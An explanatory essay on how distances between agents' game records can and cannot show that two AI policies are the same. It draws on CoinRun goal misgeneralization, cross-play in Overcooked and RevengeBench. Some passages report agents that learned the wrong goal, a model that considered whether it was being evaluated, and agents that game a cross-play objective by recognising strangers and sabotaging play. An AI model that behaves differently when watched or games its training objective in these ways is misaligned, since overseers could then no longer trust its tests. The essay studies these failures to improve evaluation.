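The racing drivers would suit a test that combines several standards. Because they are programs, researchers could place all 25 in the same situations and calculate the true policy distance for each of the 300 pairs, compared with ten pairs per game in the tabletop study. They could then use the same logs to test which measures identify the drivers, which put their settings in order, and which follow the policy distance.

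## What a distance between records shows about an AI system

People usually measure the distance between two sets of game records to draw a conclusion, such as that a new version of an AI system can safely replace the old one. Four such conclusions are tempting and can be right, but each needs a premise that the records alone cannot establish.

### "The records match, so the agents are the same"

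This argument has two premises: the agents played the same game under the same conditions, and their records are no further apart than two batches of games by a single agent. The conclusion is that the agents have the same policy.

The argument is strong when the log is complete and the games cover every situation that matters. Agents that choose differently in a position they often reach will soon produce different records. But the formula for complete records implies that a position the agents never reach adds nothing to the distance.

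An agent's play during training may not show which goal it has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

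Suppose we compare one of these agents with an agent that really seeks the coin. While the coin stays at the end, both can play exactly the same games, so no measure of their records can tell them apart.

An agent that heads for the wall would also produce the same games. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going. But a second network in the system, which estimates future score during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two networks had learned different rules, and games with a solid wall did not show the difference.

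Records that contain only results can mislead even when the coin has been moved. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that switched at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, rather than any tendency to seek the coin.

Levels in which the two rules lead to different play can be rare. If the coin is somewhere else in 2% of levels and the agents play identically in the other 98%, the total variation between their complete records is at most 0.02, even though the agents pursue different things. A batch of 100 games would have a 13% chance of including no levels where the coin is somewhere else.

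Such levels can still have a large effect in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to seek it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the problem to averaging. If levels that reveal the wrong rule are rare, an agent following that rule loses little average score, so ordinary training does little to correct it. The paper's method instead trains agents to limit their worst expected regret, the gap between their score and the best achievable one. In experiments, this made the failure less frequent but did not always prevent it. A comparison of records could likewise report the largest distance for any type of level as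 well as the average.

### "The records match under test, so they will match in use"

The premises are that two agents' records match in a test and that neither agent will change afterwards. The conclusion is that their records will also match when people use the agents.

A version of this argument is sound. If the log is complete, matching records imply a small average policy distance over the states in the test. If no state is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the average policy distance in use is at most c times the average in the test. With c equal to 5, an average distance of 0.01 in the test guarantees an average of at most 0.05 in use. But if a state occurs in use that never occurred in the test, no value of c is large enough, so the guarantee no longer applies.

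New partners can easily create such states. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain that agents that train together adapt to one another and that their joint behaviour determines which trajectories they experience. Replacing one of them with a new partner changes those trajectories.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver meals together. An AI cook trained in self-play might always receive onions from its right. If a person brings them from the left, the AI faces a situation it has never encountered and may respond badly. Two AI cooks with identical self-play records could respond to this person differently.

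A test can also differ from use in ways that the agent detects. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. The argument lacks a premise about what cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. The paper criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this belief changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

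One way to estimate how much signs of a test change a model's behavior is to give the model the same tasks with and without those signs, then compare the distance between the two sets of records with the noise floor. This works only if the version without the signs looks like ordinary use to the model.

### "The records differ, so the strategies differ"

If two agents played the same game under the same conditions and the distance between their records is well above the noise floor, it is reasonable to conclude that their policies differ somewhere. A difference in policy does not by itself show that they follow different strategies, because many such differences have no effect on how a player approaches the task.

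Sarkar and colleagues give the example of two Overcooked teams that divide the work in the same way but walk different routes around the kitchen. The routes do not get in a partner's way, so a player could switch teams without lowering the score. A measure based on action probabilities still treats the two teams as entirely different.

They suggest checking such differences with *cross-play*, which pairs agents that trained separately and measures how well they do together. Ni and colleagues turn the result into a similarity between two teams, A and B:

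s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

J is the average score of a pair, and the subscripts give each player's role. If the original teams score 100 and 80 and the mixed pairs score 85 and 86, the similarity is 171/180, or 0.95. If the mixed pairs score only 20 and 25, the similarity is 45/180, or 0.25.

Cross-play can also reveal a difference that the records don't show. In a signalling game that Ni and colleagues describe, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. A right guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Suppose one pair uses A, B, C and D for the numbers 1 to 4, and another pair swaps B and C. Both pairs always guess correctly, so a log of only the numbers and guesses looks the same for both. If we swap the Bobs and they keep their old codes, they are right about 1 and 4 and wrong about 2 and 3. The average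 score and the similarity are then both 0.

This check needs the agents themselves, not just their records, and it shows only whether a difference matters to a partner. A difference that is harmless to a partner might still matter to an opponent or a game designer. The similarity can also exceed 1, because mixed pairs sometimes do better than the original teams.

Using cross-play as a training target causes a more serious problem. To produce varied teams, researchers can reward agents for scoring well with their own partners and badly with members of other teams. The agents can meet this target by learning to recognise strangers and sabotage the game. Sarkar and colleagues describe an Overcooked player that puts a plate in an odd place at the start. Its usual partner picks the plate up. If the plate stays there, the player treats its partner as a stranger and stops cooperating. Cross-play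 scores are then low even if the two teams cook in the same way.

To solve this, Sarkar and colleagues start some games with a random mixture of moves from familiar and unfamiliar pairings, then switch without notice to ordinary play with the usual partner. An agent that reacts to an ignored plate by sabotaging the game would then often hurt its own team.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues proposed a more general remedy in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (November 2025). They require each agent's policy to be a *best response* to at least one possible partner, meaning that no other policy would score higher with that partner. This rules out actions that lower the shared score whatever the partner does.

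The training method gives each agent a partner called a manipulator. The agent is trained only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator plays so that the agent learns a policy that does badly with the other teams. The researchers discard the manipulators after training. Lauffer and colleagues report that the method eliminates the sabotage seen in earlier methods.

The best-response requirement alone would not rule out all sabotage, because it depends only on states that the agent and that one partner reach together. If placing the plate does not lower the score, a player that sabotages anyone who leaves it there is still a best response to a partner who always picks it up. Training also includes some games with the other agents, with a small reward for scoring well. Lauffer and colleagues added these games so that agents would not meet completely unfamiliar partners in evaluation,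 but the games should also discourage this kind of sabotage.

Cross-play is therefore more trustworthy for agents not trained to lower it. If they were, someone should look at the games behind a low score.

### "A smaller distance to a model record means better work"

The last inference is that if one agent's record is closer than another's to a record of the task done well, that agent did better.

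*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, July 2026) used this idea to train a language model that calls external tools, such as a search program. A quarter of the model's reward depended on exp(−d), where d is the edit distance between its list of tool calls and a reference list. Each call added, removed or replaced increases d by 1, and using the right tool with the wrong inputs increases it by 0.5. Another quarter of the reward depended on the final answer, and the remaining half on how well the run followed a set of procedural rules.

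The best argument for this reward is that following the procedure is sometimes part of the job. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a medical system that makes the right recommendation but skips a required check for reasons not to give a treatment. In their own tasks, a program produces each model list by following a prescribed procedure, so there is a right sequence by construction.

Training raised the model's share of correct answers on the full benchmark from 13% to 57% and cut its average number of tool calls from 50.5 to 9.1. These gains came from all three parts of the reward together, so they do not show how much the edit distance contributed.

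The inference fails when a task has several good sequences. Suppose an agent has to look up three unrelated facts with three different tools, which it can do equally well in any of six orders. If the model list contains only one of them, each of the other five is two edits away and scores exp(−2), or about 0.14, instead of 1. This lowers the total reward by 0.216, almost as much as the 0.225 lost for a wrong answer in the correct format. The loss could be larger if the sequence also breaks a rule about order.

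Edit distance also doesn't measure how much a mistake matters. Leaving out the medical check counts as one edit, the same as adding an unnecessary but harmless search.

A model that follows a prescribed procedure more closely than others may still give fewer correct answers. Before any of this training, Elkoussy and Perez tested how well seven other language models followed the procedural rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B passed 69% of those checks, the highest share of the seven, but was correct only 43% of the time. Which model did better depends on whether the user needed the procedure or only the answer.

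Rules are often a better standard than a single reference record, because they can require only the parts of the order that matter. For example, a rule in Elkoussy and Perez's language can require that a citation eventually follow every search, without specifying what happens in between. However, someone who knows the task has to write the rules.

### How much chosen experiments add

The permeable wall in CoinRun distinguished between two explanations that ordinary games could not. Langosco and colleagues relate this to the problem of inferring a goal from behaviour. Some ambiguity is permanent but harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Other goals would lead to different behaviour, but only in situations that have not yet come up. An experiment can resolve this second kind of ambiguity by creating one of those situations.

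RevengeBench, the benchmark in which language models imitate hidden game-playing programs, also tests how much such experiments help. Rahmani and colleagues released it in June 2026 and took the programs from about 15,000 files that language models had written for coding tournaments. For each game, they selected 40 distinct working programs and used the strongest 15 as hidden targets.

A model has five rounds to write a program that imitates a target program. In each round, it sees 20 games between the target and other programs. These games are all it has in the passive version, while in the active version it can also write up to five opponents of its own. The final score is the average distance between the imitation's actions and the target's in new games against ordinary opponents, so lower is better. Using other programs from the pool as the imitation, without any learning, gives an average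 score of 0.35.

| Language model | Passive logs only | With chosen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Most of the improvement over 0.35 came from passive logs. Rahmani and colleagues count gains from experiments in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but their averages, rounded to two decimals, show 12 gains, three ties and five losses.

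Even DeepSeek's gains are uncertain. The largest were 0.07 or 0.08, in three games, with standard errors between 0.06 and 0.09 if we treat the active and passive results as independent. Comparing the two versions target by target might be more precise, since both used the same targets.

The quality of the experiments varied too. GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoided both walls and occupied squares, so games would last longer and reach more varied states. GPT-5.4-mini often wrote opponents that did nothing. Better analysis may matter more than extra experiments. With a different set of coding tools and more reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 reduced its average distance from 0.15 to 0.08, a larger improvement than experiments gave any model in the table.

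However, the scoring probably understates what experiments can do. It uses games against ordinary opponents, where passive logs already cover most of the relevant states, so finding out how the target behaves in a rare situation would improve a model's score only slightly. The CoinRun experiment was valuable because it tested a situation outside the ordinary games.

The targets were also easier to study than many real systems because they did not learn between games, hide their strategies or react to being probed.

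### What to report with a distance

A distance between records is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions that produced it. The table lists what a report should include, with invented entries for two CoinRun agents whose records are 0.07 apart.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Games | 500 levels per agent, the same levels for both, with the coin always at the right-hand end |
| Opponents and partners | No other players, only the game's built-in enemies |
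| What the log contains | The agent's position and action in every frame, but not the position of the coin |
| Noise floor | 0.06 between two batches of 500 levels by the same agent |
| States covered | All parts of the levels, but never a coin anywhere except at the end |

For games with several players, the report should say whether the agents played copies of themselves, a fixed set of opponents or people. For language models, it should also say whether anything in the task could have revealed that it was a test.

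The noise floor has to come from the same game and batch size, because noise varies greatly between games. Rahmani and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B five times on every target and calculated how consistently its scores distinguished the targets, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. The result was 0.85 in poker but only 0.07 in Halite, a game played on a grid.

The states covered are the hardest item to report because nobody can list every situation that did not occur. But a report can name the important situations and count how many games each one appears in. If a situation could arise by chance but did not appear in 500 independent games, we can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 0.6% of games played under the same conditions. This limit does not apply to games with different opponents, partners or rules.
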